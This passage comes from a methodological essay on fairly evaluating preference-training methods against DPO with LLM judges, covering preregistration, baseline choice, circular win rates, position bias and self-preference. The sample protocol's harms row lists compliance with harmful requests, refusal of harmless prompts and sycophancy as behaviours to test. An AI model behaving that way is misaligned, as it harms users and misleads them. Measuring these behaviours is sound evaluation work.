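The other paper shows that a registered plan can be badly designed. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to know whether a language model could tell from partial reasoning if a solution would turn out correct. They registered two reliability tests that the observing model had to pass first, and it failed both. When it assessed the same candidates twice, the two rankings had a median correlation of 0.40, against a required 0.90. When they repeated 100 identical requests a day later, 78 produced the same ranking of ten candidates, short of the required 99.

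Registering the measure in advance stopped the researchers from switching to a more favorable one after seeing the result. The same 100 repeats gave 95% agreement on the top candidate and 98.6% agreement on the order of each pair, and with these measures they could have called the model nearly stable.

But they had set both thresholds without a pilot study, and models of this kind could not have met them. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of the study's calls would have revealed this. In about 84% of the tasks in the first test, the candidates were all correct or all wrong, so there was little to rank. The failures are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary win rates than the headline figures suggest. Win rates depend on pairs, for which agreement was 98.6%, although Yorke's rerun of an Arena-Hard judge changed far more than 1.4% of outcomes.

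Later repeats showed that the delay hadn't caused the problem, since rankings agreed about as often within a day (80.5%) as between days (80.0%). Models from four providers had similar problems. Zhu and Zhang conclude that researchers should measure a judge's stability before they set any threshold that depends on it. This conflicts with the advice to use an unreleased judge, which nobody can test in advance. Researchers could get both benefits by using an existing judge as the primary one and adding a future judge as a check.

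### A sample protocol

Here is a one-page protocol for comparing a new preference-optimization method, X, with well-tuned DPO. The numbers are examples and would change with a team's budget.

| Heading | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Question | Starting from the same SFT model and preference data, does X produce answers that the judge prefers to DPO's? |
| Training | The researchers try 20 settings per method and choose by win rate against the SFT model on 300 development prompts. They then train five new models per method and test the last checkpoint of each. |
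| Primary endpoint | The win rate of X against DPO, averaged over five pairs of models, with a 95% confidence interval that allows for differences between prompts and between training runs. |
| Prompts | 1,250 new requests that users write after registration. Nobody on the team reads them until all ten models are final. |
| Judge | One dated version of a named model, with its full instructions and settings. It sees each pair in both orders, without model names. A pilot on development prompts measures how often its verdicts change on a rerun. |
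| Tie rule | X scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, and ½ otherwise. An unreadable verdict gets one rerun and then makes the prompt a tie. |
| Second judge | The first eligible model released after registration judges the same answers under the same instructions. |
| Human check | Three people judge each of 250 randomly chosen pairs, and the researchers use these labels to correct the primary win rate. |
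| Harms | 1,000 prompts for each of four measures: compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, false statements and sycophancy. The SFT model, DPO and X all take the same tests. |
| Stopping rule | The judge runs once on the full set. The researchers don't look at partial results or add prompts or models. A training run that crashes gets one restart. |
| Claims | "The judge prefers X" requires a confidence interval entirely above 50%. "People prefer X" requires the same of the corrected win rate. "X improves alignment" also requires that X is not 2 points or more worse than DPO on any harm. |
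| Changes | A public log gives the date and reason for each change. The paper labels all other analyses exploratory. |

With one pair of models and no ties, 1,250 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 54%. The protocol compares X with DPO directly and gives DPO as many tuning attempts as X, so that X can't win just because it got more tuning.

The rule on harms is deliberately sensitive. A 2-point rise in one of four tests could be due to chance, in which case the rule would block a true claim. That error is less serious than announcing an alignment gain for a model that has become more dangerous.

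The evaluation would be cheap. The primary comparison needs 12,500 judgments, which would cost about $250 at the price quoted for the standard Arena-Hard. The human check needs 750 judgments, which would cost about $225 at the rate AlpacaEval reported for crowd workers. Training fifty models would cost far more, but researchers already have to tune their methods, and without repeated runs they can't tell whether a method is better or just got lucky.

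### Objections and replies

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) present the arguments through two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Søgaard et al. would themselves require it only for research in which errors could do serious harm.

Socart's main worry is that preregistration would discourage exploration. Much good research starts without a hypothesis, and he cites a study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, whose findings the researchers could hardly have predicted. If registration became prestigious, supervisors might steer students towards safe, predictable questions. Zeny replies that exploratory work needn't register as long as it is labelled as exploratory. That reply works well for win rates, because researchers can explore freely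 while inventing a method, but "our method beats DPO" is a confirmatory claim, and a final comparison on new prompts would test it.

In another of Socart's examples, two researchers, Ann and Bob, both expect one technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that a different technique works better and publishes that result as if she had expected it all along. Bob keeps looking for data sets until his favourite wins. Socart thinks that letting researchers rewrite their hypotheses, as Ann did, makes them less tempted to act like Bob. But Ann could still publish her discovery under a registered plan if she reported that her prediction failed and labelled the new finding exploratory.

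Another objection is that language researchers can correct the field's mistakes. Experiments are quick, code and data are often public, and a false result wastes computing time rather than costing lives. On this view, if a method doesn't beat DPO, another team will soon find out. Zeny answers that larger models are making experiments more expensive. When reruns are cheap, it is also easier to search for a favourable result. And a rerun with the same judge, prompts and baseline will tend to reproduce a result that the original team selected because it looked good under those conditions.

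Socart also argues that negative results are harder to establish, because a single success shows that a technique can work, while showing that it never works takes more than one failure. A researcher who has publicly predicted success may also try harder to find it. These problems matter less for a protocol that concerns a single comparison, since "X did not beat DPO in this test" is a modest but useful finding that doesn't require proof that X fails everywhere.

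The most serious practical objection is that registration is easy to fake. A medical trial clearly starts when the first patient receives a treatment, but a benchmark may have been public for years, so researchers can look at the results, write a plan that fits them and register it the next day. New prompts or an unreleased judge make this much harder, which is why the protocol above uses both. Researchers could still register many plans and report only the one that worked, though Thomas and colleagues point out that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes every plan public after a delay.

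Even a plan written honestly does little if nobody reads it. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. They also cite studies from several fields in which researchers often departed from their plans without saying so, or wrote plans too vague for anyone to tell whether they had followed them. Their software, RegCheck, finds the matching passages in a plan and a paper, and a language model assesses whether they agree. The user sees both passages and can check the model's assessment. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the software's accuracy.

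The case for registration is therefore strongest where a wrong result would matter most, which is close to what Søgaard and colleagues propose. A paper that offers a slightly better way to write travel posts can reasonably do without it, but a dated plan and a set of unseen prompts are worth the small effort if a company might rely on the result to decide that a model is safe enough to release.

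## Does the choice of baseline decide the result?

Researchers who register a plan in advance can still choose a baseline that the new model is almost certain to beat. Drug trials have the same weakness when a company tests its own product against a competitor's.

### When every sponsor's drug wins

By the early 2000s, several companies sold newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia and ran trials against each other's products. Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, collected 42 reports of trials comparing these drugs. They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two physicians, who didn't know the sponsors, which drug each abstract favoured. Both physicians gave the same answer for every abstract, and they picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30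 (90%). Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for possible explanations, one of which was the competitor's dose. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses caused more side effects without more benefit. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in one trial, but several trials by competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg.

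The choice of patients could also affect the result. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its rivals arrived, so a trial might enrol people whom the drug had already failed to help. Few researchers reported whether they had excluded such patients. They often described results that favoured the sponsor's drug in detail, but gave unfavourable ones a brief sentence at the end or left them out.

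Most of these problems were subtle, and Heres and colleagues could not prove that any of them had changed a result. They did not accuse the companies of trying to mislead. Companies may also have published mainly the trials they won.

### Untuned, outdated and copied baselines

In alignment research, the training settings correspond to the dose. DPO's performance depends on the constant β and on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. Researchers who try fifty settings for their own method and one for DPO may be testing DPO with poor settings without realizing it.

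Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with several related methods using the same starting models and data. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. On instruction-following tests that included AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the advantages reported in earlier papers often disappeared, and the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that no variant significantly beat plain DPO on school mathematics problems. Better tuning can also help DPO's rivals. ORPO and ASFT, which Gorbatovski and colleagues tested, originally had no β, and adding one improved them.

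The ranking of DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant that doesn't need the SFT model during training, can depend on the paper. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 as 2.6 to 3.6 points above DPO's in four set-ups, taking the DPO figures from the paper that introduced SimPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which used DPO as its main method, SimPO gained about one point less than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, data and tests differ. But as with the antipsychotics, each method did better in the work that had adopted it.

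Researchers can make the comparison fairer by tuning both the new method and the baseline and publishing the ranges they searched. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tried seven values of β for DPO and searched over two settings for SimPO, then tuned the learning rate for the best candidates. In drug trials, Heres and colleagues suggested asking the competitor to recommend a dose for its own drug. The developers of a rival training method could likewise recommend its settings.

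Some papers copy baseline scores from earlier work instead of training the baselines themselves. Li, Xia and colleagues took their results for DPO and four other methods from the SimPO paper. This saves computing time, but any difference in software between the two laboratories then looks like a difference between methods. Li, Xia and colleagues mention that an update to the Llama 3 tokenizer sometimes inserts a duplicate marker at the start, which can affect results. The update may have hurt their own method, LMPO, so copied scores don't always favour the new method.

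The same paper reports its Arena-Hard results a little favourably. It says LMPO had the highest win rate of all the methods, but in one of the four set-ups LMPO's win rate was 13.8% and SimPO's was 14.3%. The limitations section does acknowledge that LMPO failed to beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2.

Outdated baselines are easier to spot. Claiming progress in 2026 because a model beats the 2023 baselines of AlpacaEval 2 or the first Arena-Hard is like testing a new drug against one that doctors no longer prescribe. An old model can still help compare two newer ones if it is close enough to them in strength.

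These problems also occur outside language models. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) reviews machine learning for equations that describe fluids and concludes that weak baselines made the results look too good, while selective reporting hid the failures.

### How honest wins can form a circle

A circle of winners doesn't prove that anyone ran an unfair test. Take three dice with three equally likely faces each:

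- A has 2, 4 and 9
- B has 1, 6 and 8
- C has 3, 5 and 7

A roll of A against B has nine equally likely outcomes. A's 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, and its 9 beats everything, so A wins in five of the nine. B's 6 beats two of C's faces and its 8 beats all three, so B also wins in five. C's 3 beats one of A's faces, and its 5 and 7 beat two each, so C wins in five as well. A therefore beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, or about 56%, although all three dice average 5.

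Suppose the numbers on the dice represent the quality of the answers that three models might give to a prompt. Even with a judge who always picks the better answer, A would beat B in most comparisons, B would beat C, and C would beat A. With B as the baseline, A scores 56% and C scores 44%, so a paper would rank A above C even though C would win a direct comparison.

Circles can also arise because models are good at different things. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of coding, advice and poetry prompts. From best to worst, the judge ranks the models A, B, C on coding, B, C, A on advice, and C, A, B on poetry. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts, even though the judge's ranking on every prompt is consistent.

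*Long Run Non-Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* (Demler and Győrffy-Kerekes, 2026) studies the same problem in clinical trials, some of which now report how often treated patients do better than untreated ones in pairwise comparisons. Once a drug has become standard care, ethics usually prevents researchers from testing its successor against a placebo. If the new drug beats the standard one, and the standard one beat the placebo, researchers would like to conclude that the new drug would also beat the placebo. With pairwise comparisons, this doesn't always follow, and the placebo could beat the new drug. Testing more patients wouldn't help, because the problem comes from the outcomes themselves rather than from a small sample.

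They give a condition that rules out a circle of three when the outcomes are independent and there are no ties:

P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) ≥ ½.

Their estimates for two anti-stroke drugs show how hard this condition is to meet. Dabigatran beat warfarin in about 60% of pairs, and warfarin beat the care of the 1980s in about 72%. The product is 0.43, below the ½ needed to guarantee that dabigatran beats the older care. Among women the estimates were 64% and 86%, giving a product of 0.55, so Demler and Győrffy-Kerekes conclude that dabigatran must also beat the older care for them. But the product falls below ½ if either estimate is replaced by the lower end of its confidence interval. The circles in their worked examples come from invented distributions, so the paper shows that circles are possible in trials, not that they are common.

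Their condition doesn't apply directly to a benchmark, where the models' results aren't independent because they all answer the same prompts. Counting prompts gives a stricter condition. If A beats B on 80% of prompts and B beats C on 75%, both must happen on at least 55% of prompts, and a consistent judge would prefer A to C on all of those. In general, the two win rates must add up to at least 150% to guarantee that A beats C, so two win rates of 55%, which add up to only 110%, don't guarantee it.

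### How often judges produce circles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular preferences in practice, using the AlpacaEval prompts and 20 models. Their first measure is the share of prompts on which a judge's three verdicts on three models are inconsistent, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed widely in strength and 8.5% when all three were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 21% to 23% regardless of how close the models were.

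A second measure also captures milder inconsistency. It averages the distance between the judge's probability for each pair and the probability that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two pairs, with 0 meaning a perfect match. GPT-4 Turbo's average rose from 0.11 for models far apart to 0.14 for close ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was about 0.26 throughout.

Much of the inconsistency came from position bias. Showing GPT-4 Turbo each pair in both orders reduced the inconsistency by 17% to 44%, compared with picking the order at random. Some inconsistency remained even on prompts where the order did not change which answer the judge preferred. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made inconsistent preferences more common, and allowing ties made both problems worse.

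These inconsistencies mostly disappeared in the averages. When each pair of answers was shown in both orders, Xu and colleagues found no three of the 20 models whose overall win rates formed a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The size of a lead was less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

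Small discrepancies like this were enough to change the ranking. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline, only four models kept the same rank throughout. On average, any two of these rankings put 61% of the models in the same position. This measure is strict because swapping two neighbours changes two positions, and some swaps may be sampling noise between models of nearly equal strength.

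Comparing every model with every other raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking slightly, from 0.950 to 0.964, using length-controlled results in both cases. With 20 models, however, this takes 190 comparisons, instead of 19 with a single baseline. Xu and colleagues also propose a tournament that matches a new model with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a list of 20 then takes five comparisons, with almost the same accuracy.

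### Twenty-two baselines and five judges

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much a badly chosen baseline can distort a ranking. Five open models judged every pairing of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 judgments. This let the researchers rank the models as if any one of the 22 had been the only baseline, then compare that ranking with the same judge's ranking from all the pairings and with Arena's ranking from human votes.

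The table gives Kendall correlations for the best and the worst baseline under each judge.

| Judge | Match with the judge's full ranking, best → worst | Match with the human ranking, best → worst |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 → 0.818 | 0.581 → 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 → 0.662 | 0.590 → 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 → 0.766 | 0.495 → 0.200 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 → 0.801 | 0.505 → 0.295 |
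| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 → 0.818 | 0.419 → 0.257 |

The drops range from 0.14 to 0.29 for the full ranking and from 0.16 to 0.30 for the human ranking, though a summary table in the same paper gives ranges of 0.13 to 0.19 and 0.18 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline put 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order relative to the full ranking, and the worst put 21. So even a poor baseline orders most pairs the same way as the full ranking when the models are as varied as these.

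The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of baseline. When the judges compared all the pairs, their correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, a difference of 0.18. Papers often explain why they chose a judge, but many just accept the benchmark's default baseline.

The worst baseline in every row was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model and the strongest of the 22 in DeepSeek-V3's full ranking. Weak baselines also tended to do badly, though less consistently. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of that ranking, was second worst, or tied for it, under three judges but better than average under the other two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 models. Two mid-level models, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, reproduced the full ranking best (0.964), and the much weaker Falcon 40B was worst (0.600). A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind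 of model that AlpacaEval 2 uses as its baseline, was second worst (0.782).

Extreme baselines do badly because they produce the same verdict for almost every model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, and when two models both lose, the prompt doesn't show which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline, counting a slight loss and a clear loss as different. On average, 45.5% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline, 50.9% with Llama 4 Maverick and 61.1% with o3-mini.

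Arena-Hard v2.0 already uses o3-mini as its baseline for the hard prompts, which is a good choice for these 22 models. It won't remain a good choice, because a baseline in the middle of one generation of models will be near the bottom of the next.

An extreme baseline also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and a new method beats DPO 55% of the time in direct comparison. The new method would score 55% against a baseline that DPO beats half the time, a lead of five points over DPO. It would score 12% against a baseline that DPO beats only 10% of the time, a lead of two points. The random error also shrinks, but proportionally less than the lead does.

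The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how a direct comparison would turn out from published results. The small gain Luo and colleagues reported on AlpacaEval 2 would correspond to beating ordinary DPO about 52% of the time, and their larger gain on Arena-Hard to about 56%. Only a direct comparison could confirm these figures.

### How many prompts a shared baseline needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts researchers need to tell two models apart by comparing each with the same baseline. The first column below is the better model's share of wins among the informative prompts. With the totals shown, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting that model's lead.

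| Better model's share | Informative prompts needed | Total, most informative baseline (61%) | Total, least informative baseline (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

With its 750 prompts, Arena-Hard v2.0 can reliably detect a 60% share with any of these baselines, but it can't reliably detect a 55% share even with the best one. The gap between two versions of a training method is often as small as a 55% share. A test that also uses the margin of each verdict lowers the number of prompts needed to detect that share from 1,143 to 930 at an average level of informativeness, which is still more than the benchmark has.

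These totals are somewhat low. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that the new method is worse, would need about a quarter more prompts. An ordinary win rate also counts slight and clear losses alike, so fewer prompts are informative than assumed in the table. With o3 as the baseline, at most about a third of the prompts would be informative, and detecting a 55% share would take at least 1,850 prompts.

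Adding prompts doesn't make every baseline reliable. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average baseline needed about 600 prompts to match the human ranking roughly as well as the full set of comparisons did. With o3 as the baseline, the match was still much worse even with all 750 prompts.

### Three questions that need different baselines

"Better than the baseline" can answer at least three questions, and papers often use one win rate for all of them.

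| Question | Right baseline | What a clear win supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training help? | The starting model, usually the SFT model | The judge prefers the answers after this training to those before it |
| Is the new method better than existing ones? | The best rival method, with the same starting model, data and tuning effort | The judge prefers the new method's answers to those of the best known alternative |
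| Should the new model replace the current one? | The model that people use now, with its usual settings | The judge prefers the new model's answers to the ones users get today |

The first comparison, against the SFT model, is the easiest to win. In the results Li, Xia and colleagues list, all seven preference methods beat the SFT model in all four set-ups on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Such a win shows that a method has an effect, but not that a new method is needed. The gain may not even come from learning from preferences, because the trained model has also seen more data. To check this, researchers could give the SFT model the same amount of extra training on the preferred answers alone.

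The starting model is also a useful baseline for choosing settings. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) picked the settings and checkpoints for DPO and a standard RLHF method by their win rates against the SFT model. It made these choices on separate prompts and used AlpacaEval only for the final test.

A claim that a new method improves on DPO should usually be tested by comparing the two models directly, rather than by comparing each with a third. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend the same whenever there is a natural opponent, such as a similar existing method. A direct test avoids the problem of circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it compares the pair in question. It can also separate the two models on prompts where a distant baseline beats both. With 750 prompts, it takes 750 comparisons instead of 1,500.

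For three models, testing every pair takes no more comparisons than testing all three against an outside baseline. With more models, researchers can run only the pairs they make claims about. A shared baseline makes sense for a leaderboard that ranks dozens of models, and that baseline should be a model of middling strength. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a trial run with as few as ten prompts and three models was usually enough to identify the least informative baselines.

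The third question matters most to a company deciding what to release. The other two comparisons can't settle it, because a method can beat both the SFT model and DPO on a small research model and still produce something far worse than the current product. Lu and colleagues' DPO model, for example, easily beat its starting model but lost heavily to GPT-4. AI developers can run all three comparisons, unlike doctors, who often can't ethically test a new drug against a placebo.

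Researchers have a better reason to rely on a third model when they can't access a rival. Its developers may not have released it, or may have withdrawn it. Saved answers solve much of this problem, since a judge needs only the text. AlpacaEval already supplies the answers of the models on its leaderboard, and Xu and colleagues used them to compare 20 models without running any of them. If papers published their models' answers along with their win rates, later researchers could compare models directly and pay only for the judging.

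A direct comparison between two methods cannot show whether both made the model worse. A paper that tests its method against DPO should therefore also report how each method does against the starting model.

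## Can the judge be blinded?

A comparison is unfair if the judge favors one side, even when the baseline is well chosen. Clinical trials guard against this bias by blinding the people who assess the patients. The evidence that blinding matters is mixed but strongest for subjective outcomes, and a preference verdict is subjective.

### What blinding changes in trials

Researchers measure the effect of blinding with a ratio of odds ratios. They code each odds ratio so that a value below 1 means the treatment helped, then divide the odds ratio from unblinded assessors by the one from blinded assessors. If this ratio is 0.64 and blinded assessors find an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would find 0.51, a much larger benefit.

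In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) reviewed 24 studies of how flaws in trials affect their results. One study of subjective yes-or-no outcomes gave a ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Four others analysed subjective and objective outcomes together, with a pooled ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), or almost no effect. Assessors have little room to misjudge objective outcomes such as death, so including them can hide a bias in the subjective ones.

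The figure of 0.64 comes from *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), which compared blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. The unblinded assessors produced this large exaggeration by misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients, and the two groups could still agree closely overall. Similarly, a judge that wrongly gave the new model an extra 3% of prompts would turn a true win rate of 50% into 53%, while still agreeing with an unbiased judge on 97% of prompts.

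A larger study of 1,153 trials by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, found no such effect. For subjective outcomes reported by assessors, the ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). They warn that confounding or imprecision could explain the result, and they still recommend blinding as a safeguard. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* points out that the study compared different trials, which may differ in more than blinding. Studies that compared assessors within the same trials found exaggerations of 27% to 36%.

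In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled three within-trial studies covering 83 trials and got a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), which they rate as moderate-certainty evidence. The only estimate adjusted for other flaws in the trials was 1.04, which they rate as very low certainty. The within-trial evidence is more relevant to win rates, because two judges can assess the same pair of answers. It suggests that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits, though by an uncertain amount.

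### What swapping the order removes

The order of the answers is the easiest clue to control, but it still affects recent judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position both times for 24% of pairs, which reversed its verdict on the models. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%.

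The direction of the bias also depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports cases in which a judge comparing two summaries picked the same position in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in 794 of 795 such cases, GPT-4o-mini in 273 of 300, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 68 of 106.

A simple model shows what swapping does. Let Δ be the new model's advantage in the judge's eyes, in log-odds, and b the judge's lean towards the first position. The new model wins with probability σ(Δ + b) when its answer comes first and σ(Δ − b) when it comes second, so the average over both orders is

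win rate = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)].

If the two answers are equally good, Δ is 0 and the win rate is 50% however large b is. Swapping the order therefore removes the false advantage, but it doesn't restore the judge's sensitivity to real differences. With Δ = 0.5, an unbiased judge would give the new model a 62% win rate, while a judge with b = 2 would give it only 55%. Picking the order at random gives the same expected win rate, with more noise.

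This loss of sensitivity matters most for similar models. Brocai and Becker found that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, and two versions of the same model will produce many close pairs. Liu and colleagues discarded pairs on which the verdict changed with the order, reasoning that the answers were too similar or the judge was guessing. That is sensible for testing judges, but a win rate based only on the remaining pairs would describe an easier set of prompts.

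Swapping the order of the answers also can't remove a bias towards something in the answers themselves. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave judges a right and a wrong answer to the same question, one in English and the other in another language. Most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct, even though the researchers averaged over both orders for every judge except GPT-5.1. The order within a rubric can also affect judgments. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score answers with a rubric, and found that changing from a fixed order within the rubric to a balanced one changed GPT-OSS-120B's top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases.

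### A hidden name is not a hidden source

Hiding the models' names removes one bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 of 200 one-sentence story elements. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7. For each judge, the researchers paired one of its own selections with one by another model that it had scored about equally without labels. They then showed the judge each selection labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model".

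The label "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label. In a repeat with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

Removing the labels may not hide which model produced an answer. The ten models selected from story elements that were already written, so the wording could not identify them, but a simple classifier still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Ordinary answers contain more clues, such as length, headings and stock phrases. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, to identify which of three similar models had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared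 with about 33% by chance.

### Self-preference or better answers?

A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's scores with "gold" judgments that stand in for real quality. If the gold judgments favour the judge's answers 60% of the time, only the remaining ten percentage points count as bias.

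Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still overstates self-preference, because a judge that answered a question badly may also struggle to recognize a bad answer to it, whoever wrote it. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival, and measured how likely the judge was to choose that one. They estimate self-preference as the difference between the two probabilities.

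Here are some of their results on AlpacaEval prompts, where a panel of three other models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

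The smallest of the three Qwen models chose its own worse answer about half the time, but it chose other models' worse answers about as often, so it was probably guessing. The largest made this mistake less often, but more than half of its errors reflected a preference for its own answer. Across the 37,448 comparisons in all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues found that uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

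The remaining bias could still distort a win rate. If a judge's own answer is worse on half the prompts, an excess of 11.9 points on those prompts would add about six points to its model's win rate. The bias can also run the other way. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it was less likely to choose the worse summary if it had written that summary than if another model had.

Chae and colleagues tested newer models and found no self-preference on average when they hid the source. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from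 −0.05 to 0.06.

Individual judges differed widely from that average. The task also removed the style and wording that might let a judge favour its own chat answers. Together, the two studies suggest that early reports overstated self-preference, but that a particular judge can still have enough of it to matter when two training methods differ by only a few points.

### When the labeller is also the judge

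A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its ratings. UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains GPT-4's ratings of answers from several models. Researchers often train on it and then report results on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge is also a GPT-4 model. The resulting model may win partly because it has learned to write answers that GPT-4 models rate highly.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this combination to test a variant of DPO on a Mistral model. The variant had a length-controlled win rate of 22.5%, compared with 20.6% for DPO. It also beat DPO, by 54.7% to 48.2%, on a Llama 3 model trained on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, a separate reward model. The second result makes it less likely that GPT-4's labels alone explain the first, though a reward model may also have learned from GPT-4's judgments.

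Comparing two methods trained on the same labels partly protects against bias toward the labeller's tastes, since both methods could learn those tastes. The comparison can still be biased if one method fits the labels more closely. A comparison with the SFT model is more vulnerable to this bias because the SFT model hasn't trained on those labels.

Li and colleagues call this problem preference leakage. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the trained copies' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

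For each pair of judges, the leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means a student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

Li and colleagues then varied the link between the training data and the judge. The students were Mistral-7B models, and the judges came from the GPT and Gemini families.

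| Training data | Judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by a model | The same model | 23.6% |
| Answers written by a model | A different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Answers written by a model | An older series from the same family | 2.8% |
| Preference labels from a model, used for DPO | The same model | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to the UltraFeedback case. If the two judges' win rates average 50%, its score corresponds to a win rate of 52.6% from the related judge and 47.4% from the other. On Arena-Hard alone the score was 7.7%, or 53.9% and 46.1%. These gaps are much smaller than the one for training on a judge's own answers, but about as large as many reported differences between training methods.

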